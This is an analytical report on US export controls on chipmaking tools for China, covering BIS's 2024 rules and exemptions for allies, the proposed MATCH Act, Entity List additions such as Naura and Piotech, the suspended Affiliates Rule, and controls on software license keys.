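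A tool that falls under US law only because it contains a US-origin chip seems to be outside US law altogether while the exemption lasts, because the zero de minimis provision that covers it does not apply to exempt shipments. Few tools depend on that provision alone, since most also contain foreign chips that create a component link.

The other difficulty is that the exemption lifts only the China-wide requirement and does not mention the separate rule for known advanced factories, which applies to anything subject to the EAR. Read literally, that rule could still require a US licence for a Dutch machine bound for such a factory. BIS probably did not intend this, because it justified the exemption by saying that allied governments could control the tools themselves. A cautious exporter would still want confirmation.

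### The 33 countries

The list consists of Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and 29 European countries: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

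The exemption does not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia. South Korea and Israel have their own toolmakers, and foreign toolmakers manufacture in Singapore and Malaysia.

BIS gave membership of multilateral control regimes as one reason for the exemption, but membership does not fully explain these absences. Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. South Korea is a member, and BIS gave no other reason for leaving it out.

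### Who can use the exemption

For the stricter class of tools, the company making the shipment must be in an exempted country, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may have its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The company's nationality does not otherwise matter, so a South Korean company's plant in Germany can use the exemption. A plant in South Korea cannot, even if a German company owns it.

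As worded, the exemption depends on the exporter's location rather than the machine's. If a Dutch company's Malaysian subsidiary sells a tool to China, the subsidiary is the exporter and the exemption does not apply. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the Dutch parent makes the sale itself and has the machine collected from a warehouse in Malaysia.

A further exemption covers exporters in any other country that has "equivalent controls", with the same bar on Chinese-owned companies. To qualify, the country must have put the tool on its own control list and apply the same licence review policy as the United States. An exporter who is unsure whether a country qualifies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

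The requirement for the same review policy is demanding. The United States generally presumes denial for advanced factories under Chinese ownership, so a government that controlled the same machine but judged each application on its merits might not qualify. The 33 listed countries do not have to meet this requirement. Portugal, for example, keeps its exemption for a deposition machine even if it does not control the machine's export.

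BIS wrote different tests for tools under the Footnote 5 rule, based on where the exporter is located, where it is headquartered and the type of tool. The tests give some relief to Country Group A:5, which contains all 33 exempted countries and a few others, including South Korea. The table shows how the tests apply to foreign-made tools covered by the new provisions. It covers only US licences required by those provisions and is based on the assumption that South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore have no equivalent controls.

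| Exporter | 3B001 deposition tool for an ordinary, unlisted factory in China | 3B993 tool for a Footnote 5 entity | 3B992 tool for a Footnote 5 entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch company, from the Netherlands | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| The same company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence | Licence | Probably no licence |
| Korean company, from South Korea | Licence | Licence | No licence |
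| Korean company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| American company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Chinese-owned plant in Germany | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Chinese-owned plant in Malaysia | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The Dutch company probably keeps part of its advantage in Malaysia because, for Footnote 5 buyers, BIS also considers where the ultimate parent is based. This is uncertain because a Malaysian subsidiary with its own head office could fit the wording of both the stricter and the more lenient description. The American company gets no such relief in Singapore because the United States is not on the list of exempted countries.

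BIS bars the Chinese-owned plant in Germany from the exemption for the most sensitive tools and requires a licence for 3B993 tools. But the plant can ship older inspection equipment to a Footnote 5 entity without a US licence, because Germany is in Group A:5.

### The negotiations of 2024

The United States acted alone in October 2022, then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own controls in 2023. Those controls did not match the American ones, especially on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes a pattern of Washington tightening its rules first and giving the two allies time to follow.

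News agencies reported in July 2024 that US officials had told the Japanese and Dutch governments they might use a foreign direct product rule if companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. ASML's shares fell by about a tenth in a day. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) confirms that the Biden administration had spent months signalling that it would use the rule to bring allies into line.

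The Dutch government was reluctant to restrict ASML, the country's most valuable technology company, on American instructions. Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said in August 2024 that he would take ASML's economic interests into account in the talks.

Japan also feared retaliation from China. According to press reports in September, Chinese officials had repeatedly warned of severe economic consequences if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota reportedly told Japanese officials that China might respond by cutting off minerals needed to make cars.

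A compromise was emerging by the end of July, when Reuters reported that the planned US rule would exempt Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. In December BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea.

In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require export licences for two of ASML's older immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i. This was a concession, but it also served Dutch interests, because BIS's zero de minimis rule no longer applied to these scanners and the Dutch government again decided whether to license them.

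According to The Asia Group, Japan and the Netherlands were expected to announce related controls within weeks in exchange for their exemptions. There is no such exchange in BIS's rule, although *New controls to deter China’s chip advancements include extraterritorial measures* (Fortnam, 2024) quotes the Commerce Department as saying it had acted "in concert with our allies and partners".

If there was a bargain, the United States carried out its side first. The exemption applied from the start and did not depend on allies adopting new controls. The Netherlands announced new controls on 15 January 2025, and Japan did so on 31 January.

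### How allied controls compare with US ones

The Dutch measure of January 2025, which took effect that April, added more measuring and inspection equipment to an export control list that already covered advanced lithography and some deposition tools. ASML said it expected no additional effect on its business.

Japan had controlled exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. In January 2025 its trade ministry proposed further controls on semiconductor-related items and added Chinese organisations to its End User List. China's commerce ministry objected, saying that more than a dozen items were affected.

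| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tools covered | Stricter and looser classes, plus many older tools for Footnote 5 entities | EUV and immersion lithography; some deposition, measuring and inspection tools | Lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning, annealing and inspection tools |
| Destinations | For most of the new controls, China, Macau and other D:5 countries | Anywhere outside the EU | Most countries, with easier terms for 42 partners |
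| Ordinary supplies to advanced factories | Licence for any item subject to the EAR | No general equivalent | No general equivalent |
| Service work at advanced factories | US persons need a licence if the owner is Chinese | No equivalent general restriction | No equivalent general restriction |
| Named companies | Entity List, with extra rules for Footnote 5 | No comparable list | End User List, aimed at weapons proliferation |
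| Tools made in other countries | Often covered, through foreign direct product rules | Not covered in the same way | Not covered in the same way |

The allied controls are stricter than the American ones in at least one case. An American seller would need no licence to send an immersion scanner with an alignment error of 2.0 nm to a Chinese factory that makes only ordinary chips, because BIS moved scanners of this kind to its looser class. A Dutch seller would need a Dutch licence, because the Netherlands controls the scanner regardless of what the factory makes. The Dutch government can still approve the sale, so a broader list does not necessarily mean fewer exports.

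US and allied controls differ less on the most advanced machines than on other items. Japan and the Netherlands mainly control particular types of equipment, while BIS also restricts ordinary supplies and older tools depending on the customer. A Dutch or Japanese company can therefore supply a Chinese factory with many unlisted items that an American company would need a licence to supply.

American toolmakers cannot service advanced Chinese factories but ASML and Tokyo Electron can, a difference that ChinaTalk calls a major gap. Chipmaking tools need regular adjustment and replacement parts, without which a factory's output and the share of its chips that work would decline. A ban on servicing would affect machines a factory already had, whereas a ban on new tools would affect it only when it wanted to expand or modernise.

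### The complaint of American toolmakers

American toolmakers have argued that allied controls put them at a disadvantage, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The rules support this argument. If an American company and a Japanese company make similar etching machines, only the American one needs a US licence to sell to a listed Chinese factory. If Japan does not control that type of machine, the Japanese company may need no licence at all. It can also promise years of maintenance, which makes its offer more attractive even where both companies could get licences for the sale.

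Moving production abroad gives American companies only limited relief. The exemption does not exclude American-owned companies, so as worded it would cover a stricter-class tool that an American company genuinely made in Japan. But BIS decided in the Applied Materials case that finishing an American machine abroad does not make it foreign. American companies have also built much of their foreign capacity in Singapore and Malaysia, which are not exempt.

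The complaint is stronger against some competitors than others. ASML has no American rival in advanced lithography, so its sales do not directly replace American ones. Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in deposition and etching, so a Chinese customer that cannot buy from one of them may be able to buy from another.

Either stricter allied controls or looser American ones would produce equal treatment. The companies' complaint therefore supports tighter rules only when combined with the security argument that China should not get the tools from anyone.

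### The MATCH Act

The Trump administration continued to press Japan and the Netherlands. In February 2025, news outlets reported that US officials had met with their Japanese and Dutch counterparts and asked them to restrict maintenance by Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers. More than a year later, Congress took up the issue.

On 2 April 2026 members of both parties announced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, helped lead the bill in the Senate, and Representative Michael Baumgartner sponsored the House version, according to Manufacturing Dive. The bill was meant to put companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same, tougher restrictions as their American competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026).

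Under the bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, several US departments would have 60 days to identify the tools and factories covered. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allies. If the talks failed, Commerce would have to extend US controls to foreign tools that used American software, technology or components.

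If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, allies would have until late July 2027 under this timetable. Other accounts mention only the 150 days, which would end on 30 May 2027.

The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) said the original bill would cover every facility run by five Chinese companies: CXMT, SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the NAND flash maker YMTC. Foreign companies would have had to end all exports to these facilities, along with all servicing and technical support. That would have included factories making ordinary chips, which BIS had deliberately allowed to buy many tools.

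The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). Lawmakers later narrowed it. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a version that bans foreign sales to CXMT, YMTC and SMIC only for facilities that Washington already bars from using American tools. Companies would need licences to service equipment there, but US officials would no longer have to follow a policy of denying those licences.

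The narrower bill may soon become law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to let it be added to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* describes the bill as a step-change in the extraterritorial reach of US export law. The bill would change a lot in practice, but US law already has much of that reach through the component link. The bill's main effect would be to remove the exemption that has spared Japanese and Dutch companies from having to apply for US licences.

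### The allies' replies

The Netherlands has opposed the bill since at least June 2026, and objected more sharply as the defence bill approached. In November its government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports his warning that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

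Sjoerdsma's warning fits the original bill better than the narrower one, under which ASML could still sell to ordinary factories and apply for permission to service advanced ones. But besides objecting to lost sales, the Dutch government says it must make its own export control decisions, and even a milder American rule would take some of them away.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination with Washington and said that European controls had no leakage. German industry has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply essential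 parts of ASML's machines.

On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". He planned to raise it with American officials at the G20 summit in Miami, according to a Reuters report cited in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could weaken the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress.

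Japan does not appear to have answered the bill publicly in similar terms, although Tokyo Electron is one of its main targets.

### Whether the exemption defeated the rule

Critics of the exemption can point out that BIS excused the largest of the foreign suppliers whose sales had prompted the tool rules. The rules still applied mainly to Korean, Israeli and Taiwanese toolmakers, plants in South-East Asia and Chinese-owned exporters. The office of Senator Kim, another sponsor of the MATCH Act, argues that US controls cannot achieve their purpose when foreign suppliers follow different rules.

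The American complaint is mostly about sales and service work that Dutch and Japanese law allows. Sefcovic did not address this complaint when he said there is no leakage, because leakage usually means that goods get past a control through smuggling or false paperwork.

One defence of the exemption is that threatening to apply the rule to allies was more useful than applying it. Japan and the Netherlands added controls soon after the package, as The Asia Group had expected, which is some evidence that the approach worked. But both governments had also tightened their controls in 2023 and 2024, before any exemption existed. The controls the Dutch added in 2025 were too small to change ASML's expectations, and neither country closed the servicing gap.

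The better argument for cooperation is that American officials cannot freely inspect a factory in the Netherlands or question engineers in Japan, so they depend on local authorities to check shipments and investigate violations. A government that considers the American rule illegitimate has little reason to help, and might tell its companies not to comply, as several European governments did in the 1982 pipeline dispute. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* expresses doubt that the United States can bring allied systems into line, which is a premise of the MATCH Act, and calls the idea "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

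BIS can already narrow the exemption without ending it, by removing Japan and the Netherlands from supplement no. 4. Exporters there could still use the exemption for countries with equivalent controls, so they would need a US licence for a stricter-class tool only if their own government controlled it less strictly than the United States does. The two governments would then have a reason to match US controls one tool at a time. They would probably object to this too, since BIS would decide which controls were equivalent.

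## The Entity List additions: toolmakers, factories and investors

BIS restricted supplies to 140 named organisations in the shorter of the two December rules. Many of them build the machines that Chinese factories would need if foreign toolmakers stopped selling to them. Of the 140, 136 are in China, two are in South Korea, one is in Japan and one is in Singapore. The four outside China are foreign units of Chinese companies that are also on the list.

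Exporters need a licence to send these organisations anything subject to the EAR, with one partial exception for a factory in Wuhan. BIS gave a reason and a licensing policy for each group.

| Group | Entries | BIS's reason | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers, suppliers and design software companies | 110 | They help to develop or make chips for military use | Presumption of denial |
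| Companies tied to Huawei | 10 | They may help Huawei support China's domestic production of advanced-node chips | Presumption of denial, with some case-by-case review for two chipmakers |
| Lithography developers | 7 | They are developing lithography with advanced factories that make chips for military use | Presumption of denial |
| Huafeng, a maker of chip testers, and its affiliates | 4 | They may divert US-origin items to other listed entities | Presumption of denial |
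| Investors | 3 | They help China's government acquire foreign chip companies and move them to China | Presumption of denial |
| Research institutes | 3 | They support advanced-node chips and military work | Presumption of denial |
| Two research and development centres, one of them SMIC's | 2 | They acquired or sought US tools or parts that could support advanced production at listed companies | Presumption of denial |
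| Wuhan Xinxin, a chipmaker | 1 | It may start developing or making advanced-node chips | General standards for listed entities and advanced factories |

BIS's explanation puts the first group at 106, but that figure leaves out the four foreign units, which BIS listed for the same reason.

The first group covers much of a chip factory's supply chain. ACM Research (Shanghai) makes cleaning machines, Skyverse makes inspection machines, and Kingsemi makes equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive material. Empyrean writes chip design software. Others supply gases, chemicals or blank wafers.

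BIS has to base each listing on "specific and articulable facts", but it published none about individual companies in this group. A gas supplier's military connection is indirect, because its product reaches a military chip only through the factory that buys it. BIS was more open about its industrial aim in the longer rule, where it wrote that it had listed some entities to impair their production of advanced-node chips and others to impair their ability to make chipmaking tools. This aim explains the choice of companies better than the military reason does.

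ACM Research (Shanghai) is a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed American company. Since the US added the subsidiary to the Entity List, the parent has needed a licence to send it even a simple part from California.

The three investors are Wise Road Capital, JAC Capital and Wingtech. BIS did not name the deals that concerned it, but all three have owned the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. Wise Road and JAC Capital led a group that bought the business from NXP in 2017 for $2.75 billion, and Wingtech later took it over. Listing an investor makes it harder to move American equipment to China from a foreign company it acquires. It does not block the acquisition itself, which is a matter for that country's investment screening.

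### Naura, Piotech and SiCarrier

Naura, based in Beijing, is China's largest maker of chipmaking tools. It sells etching, deposition, heating and cleaning machines to Chinese factories, including those of SMIC and the NAND maker YMTC. It acquired part of its cleaning business in 2018, when it bought the Pennsylvania toolmaker Akrion for $15 million.

Eleven of the 140 entries have Naura or Sevenstar in their names. Sevenstar was one of the two companies that merged to form Naura. One of the eleven, Beijing Sevenstar Flowmeter, makes devices that control how much gas enters a machine's chamber. Chinese toolmakers have often imported these devices, so by listing the company, BIS also restricted supplies to a domestic producer that might replace those imports.

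Piotech, based in Shenyang, specialises in deposition tools. Its main products use plasma to lay down insulating films at moderate temperatures, and its customers have included SMIC, Hua Hong and YMTC. BIS listed five Piotech companies, including one in Haining that works on machines for bonding wafers together, a technique used to stack chips.

SiCarrier started in Shenzhen in 2021 with money from the city government and works closely with Huawei. In 2023 it obtained a patent on a form of multipatterning that repeats the sidewall process, turning each printed line into four. BIS also listed Xinkailai, SiCarrier's equipment arm, and placed both in the Huawei group instead of with the other toolmakers.

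BIS did not disclose what any of the three had bought from abroad. Chinese toolmakers in general have imported vacuum pumps, valves, ceramic parts and radio-frequency power supplies, many from American and Japanese companies. These parts are often harder to replace than a machine's frame or chamber, because a small drift in pressure or power can ruin wafers.

### What a listing adds for a toolmaker

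The toolmaking restriction in section 744.23(a)(4) applied to these companies before December 2024. It requires a licence only if an item is on the US control list and the seller knows that the item will help to develop or produce specified chipmaking equipment or its parts. Many mechanical parts are subject to the EAR but are not on that list. Exporters call these items EAR99.

Once a toolmaker is on the Entity List, the restrictions apply whether or not a part has a control number and regardless of what the toolmaker will do with it. The table compares the toolmaking rule with the Entity List for several sales to Naura's factory in Beijing.

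| Item sold to Naura | Toolmaking rule alone | With the listing |
|---|---|---|
| American part on the control list, for an etching machine | Licence | Licence |
| Ordinary American steel valve, for the same machine | No licence | Licence |
| American part on the control list, for battery-making equipment | No licence under this rule | Licence |
| American office chair | No licence | Licence |
| Japanese valve with no link to US law | No licence | No licence |

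The second row matters most for production because an etching machine contains thousands of parts, and a missing valve can delay delivery just as a missing controller can. The listing also applies if Naura orders the valve through a trading company in Singapore, since Naura is still a party to the transaction.

As the last row shows, Naura can still replace an American valve with a Japanese one unless Japan restricts its export. A foreign-made part with some American content also falls outside US export controls if the controlled portion of that content is within the de minimis threshold and no foreign direct product rule applies.

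BIS expected the whole Entity List rule to produce about 200 more licence applications a year, or roughly 1.4 for each new entry. That is very few for companies that buy parts all year round. BIS probably assumed that most sellers would stop supplying these customers rather than apply, since it intended to refuse most applications.

### The 16 entities with Footnote 5

BIS applied Footnote 5 to nine of the new entries and seven existing ones. The footnote makes certain foreign-made chipmaking tools subject to US law when one of these entities is involved in the sale.

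| Type | New entries | Existing entries |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC companies | SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai) | SMIC; Semiconductor Manufacturing International (Beijing); Semiconductor Manufacturing South China; SMIC Northern Integrated Circuit Manufacturing (Beijing) |
| Other chipmakers | Shenzhen Pengxinxu; Si'En Qingdao; SwaySure; Wuhan Xinxin | Fujian Jinhua; PXW |
| Research bodies | Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Microelectronics; Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center (Beijing); Shanghai Integrated Circuit Equipment & Materials Industry Innovation Center; Zhangjiang Laboratory | Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center |

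BIS also tightened its licensing policy for SMIC. Since adding the company to the list in 2020, it had presumed denial only for items needed specifically for 10-nanometre or finer production. It now presumes denial for everything except supplies for making 200-millimetre wafers at a 200-millimetre factory. It reviews those case by case. Factories generally use this older, smaller wafer size for less advanced chips.

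Seven other SMIC entries, including the company's main Shanghai subsidiary, did not receive the footnote. BIS also presumes denial of license applications for these entries, with a narrower provision for case-by-case review.

BIS reviews license applications for SwaySure and Pengxinxu with a presumption of denial for most tools in the stricter class and all tools in the looser class, and it reviews applications for other items case by case. It did not allow case-by-case review for Si'En, although it listed all three companies for the same risk of helping Huawei, and it did not explain the difference.

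### Why the toolmakers have no footnote

BIS reserved Footnote 5 for organisations that develop or produce advanced-node chips, or may begin to. Naura and Piotech do neither, since they build chipmaking machines for other companies. The footnote also suits a chip factory's purchases better than a toolmaker's, because the rule behind it covers complete tools and their specially designed parts, and toolmakers buy many general-purpose parts that the rule would not cover.

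The missing footnote still leaves foreign suppliers more freedom. Suppose a Malaysian company wants to sell Piotech a component specially designed for a type of deposition machine that the Footnote 5 rule covers, and the component has the necessary link to American technology.

If Piotech is building the machine for stock, the sale does not involve a Footnote 5 entity and the rule does not apply. But the rule also covers indirect sales, so it applies to the component if the Malaysian company knows that SMIC has ordered the machine.

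A footnote on Piotech itself would have covered both cases. It would also have brought more foreign sales under US law while BIS was trying to limit the rule to advanced chip production. BIS could add the footnote to a toolmaker's listing later, but under its own criterion it would first have to find that the company was involved in developing or producing advanced-node chips, or at risk of becoming involved. BIS might be able to make that finding for SiCarrier, given its work on multipatterning.

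### Wuhan Xinxin and License Exception RFF

Wuhan Xinxin makes image sensors and flash memory for storing device software. BIS listed it because of what it might do. It is the only entity that can receive supplies under License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF), which BIS created so that listed factories not currently making advanced-node chips could still buy older equipment under supervision.

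BIS did not explain why it gave the exception only to Wuhan Xinxin. The best explanation is that the company fit the exception's purpose more clearly than the others did. BIS described only a risk that Wuhan Xinxin would move into advanced chips, and did not tie the company to Huawei or to production for military use. A complete ban would have stopped the ordinary production that BIS said it wanted to leave alone.

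The exception excludes everything in 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994, as well as the newest categories of related software and technology. Sellers can therefore supply older equipment under 3B991 and 3B992. BIS mentions only these two categories in its explanation of the Entity List rule, but the legal text also covers ordinary items with no control number.

A seller has to report to BIS at each stage:

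- It must give notice 45 days before shipping, with the factory's address, the price and a description of the item.
- It must report the installation of any chipmaking equipment within 30 days.
- If it learns that the factory has begun using the item to produce advanced-node chips, it must notify BIS within one business day.
- By 1 February each year, it must report that it has confirmed the equipment is not making such chips. This duty lasts while it services the equipment and for at least five years after its last service.

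A seller shipping a machine on 1 June would have to give notice by 17 April. If it installed the machine on 20 June, it would have to report the installation by 20 July.

License Exception RFF does not cover parts for the more sensitive tools a factory already owns. If Wuhan Xinxin has an immersion scanner classified under 3B993, an American company cannot use the exception to send even an ordinary bolt to repair it. The factory may keep the scanner but will have more trouble running it as parts wear out. The exception is therefore more useful for expanding an old production line than for maintaining a newer one.

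The footnote on Wuhan Xinxin's entry helps make License Exception RFF usable. The exception does not override section 744.23, which can require a licence for equipment when a seller does not know what a factory makes. But in December 2024, BIS excluded Footnote 5 entities from that part of section 744.23 because the Entity List already restricted supplies to them. Without the exclusion, a seller unsure what the factory made might have met every condition of the exception and still needed a licence.

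BIS expected 306 advance notices a year under the exception, nearly six a week for the one eligible factory. It clearly thought Wuhan Xinxin would keep buying a substantial amount of foreign and American equipment.

### Three removals from the Validated End-User programme

In December 2024 BIS also removed three Chinese companies from the Validated End-User programme, which dates from 2007. They were the contract chipmakers CSMC and HHGrace (part of the Hua Hong group) and the etching toolmaker AMEC. BIS said AMEC had asked to leave but gave no reason for removing the other two.

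Removal is much milder than an Entity List entry. The companies lost a standing permission to receive certain items, so their suppliers have to apply for a licence whenever another part of the regulations requires one. An American company can still sell AMEC an ordinary steel valve without a licence, but it needs one to sell the same valve to Naura.

BIS did not explain why it treated Naura and AMEC, two leading toolmakers, so differently. The two compete in etching, so a customer worried about late deliveries from Naura may be able to order from AMEC. This weakens the listing's effect on Chinese factories, although the listing still damages Naura.

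### The omission of CXMT

CXMT is the most important company missing from the 140 additions, because it is the obvious Chinese candidate to produce HBM. BIS gave no reason for leaving it out.

BIS's definition of advanced memory may partly explain why it did not list CXMT. The best CXMT chip that had been measured did not count as advanced under the December 2024 limits, so BIS would have had trouble saying that CXMT made advanced-node chips. But the definition cannot be the whole reason, because BIS listed Wuhan Xinxin for the risk of future advanced production and could have listed CXMT on the same grounds. It also applied Footnote 5 to two smaller DRAM companies, Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure.

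CXMT's omission from the Entity List mattered less after January 2025, when BIS tightened the memory limits and brought the company's newer production back under the controls on advanced factories. But a listing would apply to the whole company. Without one, an American supplier can still sell ordinary goods to a CXMT building that makes only older memory.

CXMT was placed on a different US list, the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) reports that the department added it in January 2025 and kept it on the list after a review in June 2026. DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026) describes the June decision as a return to the list, which implies that CXMT had been off it for a time. CXMT is suing to be removed. The designation mainly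 affects defence contracts and a company's reputation, and does not require exporters to get a licence.

Pressure to add CXMT to a trade blacklist continued into late 2026. On 12 November Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to deny CXMT access to American technology and keep it out of the US market (Reuters, *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market*, 2026). Shepardson reported that more lawmakers were criticising the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a key trade blacklist (*Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, 2026). BIS does not appear to have added CXMT to the Entity List by early December.

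### New companies with old customers' needs

Exporters can easily check a list of names, but the organisations on it can change faster than the list. Historically, BIS restrictions on a listed company have not extended to the companies it owns, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains, so BIS needed 11 entries for Skyverse alone, one for each company it wanted to cover. If Skyverse opened another subsidiary, the new company would not be on the list.

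A business can also continue under different ownership. BIS listed the Shenzhen chipmaker PXW in December 2022 but did not list Pengxinxu, another chipmaker in the city that it associates with Huawei, until two years later. Until then, a supplier that checked only the names on the list would not have found Pengxinxu.

BIS tried to reduce this weakness with five of the new red flags, numbered 21 to 25. Suppose an American company makes a custom gas-control unit for a Chinese toolmaker, and BIS then adds the toolmaker to the Entity List. A few months later, an unknown company orders the same unit. Red Flag 25 applies because the supplier designed the unit for a customer that is now listed, and the new customer may have taken over that company's work.

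Red Flag 24 applies if the new company shares senior managers or leading engineers with the listed toolmaker. The warning is stronger if the supplier used to sell similar products to the toolmaker. BIS does not specify how many people the companies must share, so one process engineer who leads a team could be enough to require further checks.

The listed toolmaker might instead use a distributor. Under Red Flag 21, a seller should be suspicious if it receives an order from a company with no factory for equipment that the supplier would normally install or customise for the user. A distributor would never be the final user of such a machine, so the seller has to find out who is.

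Red Flag 22 concerns equipment that may have reached China without a required licence. If a factory asks an American engineer to repair a machine that BIS would probably have refused to license, the engineer's company must find out how the factory obtained it. Otherwise, servicing the machine could itself be a violation. Red Flag 23 covers machines that a third party has altered for more advanced work.

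These flags do not ban a sale, and they depend heavily on what the supplier knows. The original maker of the gas-control unit will recognise its own design, but a competitor seeing the drawings for the first time may notice nothing unusual, and can make the sale if its other checks find no problem.

### The 50% rule and its suspension

BIS took a broader approach in September 2025 with an interim rule usually called the Affiliates Rule. If one or more parties on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users owned at least 50% of a company, the rule applied their restrictions to that company too. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that BIS modelled it on a long-standing Treasury sanctions rule.

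BIS added together the stakes of different owners on the Entity List. If Naura owned 30% of a parts maker and Piotech owned 20%, the total would be 50% and the parts maker would face restrictions. The threshold is clear, but a company can arrange its ownership to stay just below it. If Piotech sold one percentage point to an unlisted investor, the total would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer apply.

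The rule also moved much of the work to exporters, who can look up a name on the Entity List in seconds but may have to search company records in several countries to trace the owners. Fenwick notes that the rule took effect immediately, which caused difficulties for businesses that could not readily get ownership information.

When BIS listed Wingtech in December 2024, the restrictions did not cover its Dutch subsidiary, Nexperia. The Affiliates Rule later extended them to Nexperia, so exporters needed licences to send American items to a large European chipmaker that BIS had never named.

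The rule was in effect for only six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. The United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China's suspension of new export controls on rare earths, according to National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension*. Thompson Hine notes that the suspension applied to affiliates in all countries, even though it came from a deal with China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, just before it was due to end on 9 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with China, according to Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*.

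As of December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is still suspended, so BIS's list-based restrictions apply only to the entities and addresses it has named. An unlisted subsidiary of Naura can buy uncontrolled American parts for its own use without a licence under the Entity List. It cannot lawfully pass them to its parent, and a seller that knows the parts are going to Naura needs a licence. If BIS does not extend the suspension again, the 50% ownership threshold will return automatically in January.

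## Software and software keys

A company on the Entity List keeps the machines it has already bought, but it can lose the use of its software. Vendors commonly sell chip design software by subscription and control access with a software key, which is a code or small file that the program checks before it runs. The key can specify the licensed computer, the permitted features and an expiry date. After that date, the program stays installed but won't start until the vendor sends a new key.

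If the vendor needs an export licence to send a new key, BIS can cut off software that left the United States years earlier, but only once the existing key expires. If BIS listed a group of companies on the same day, and their three-year keys expired at an even rate, a third of the companies would lose access in the first year and the last would lose it after three years.

### How BIS treats a key

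BIS added a paragraph to the EAR, section 734.19(b), that gives a software key the same control number as the software it unlocks. Vendors need the same authorisation to send the key as to send the software. Vendors had to comply from 2 December 2024.

Keys can also unlock hardware. BIS's explanation places these keys under the matching software entry, so a key for hardware in 5A992 falls under 5D992. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* repeats this example, but the legal text mentions only the hardware's own control number. The matching entry is not always obvious. For a deposition machine in the stricter class, the software entry with the corresponding number is 3D001, but it expressly excludes software for such machines. The likely alternatives, 3D002 and 3D992, both require a licence for China, so the choice between them should seldom change the result.

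Suppose a chip designer in Shanghai buys a three-year subscription to American software in 2023, when the vendor needs no export licence, and BIS adds the designer to the Entity List in 2025. The vendor then needs an export licence to send the renewal key in 2026, even though the designer has used the software throughout. The rule on software keys does not require the vendor to disable the existing key, so the designer can keep using the software until that key expires.

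If a vendor already has an export licence for software, it does not need another one for the software's key unless the first licence excludes keys. BIS wrote that such a licence authorises continued access until the licence expires, but not upgrades. For example, if the licence expires in June 2027, the vendor would be unwise to issue a key in May that runs until December.

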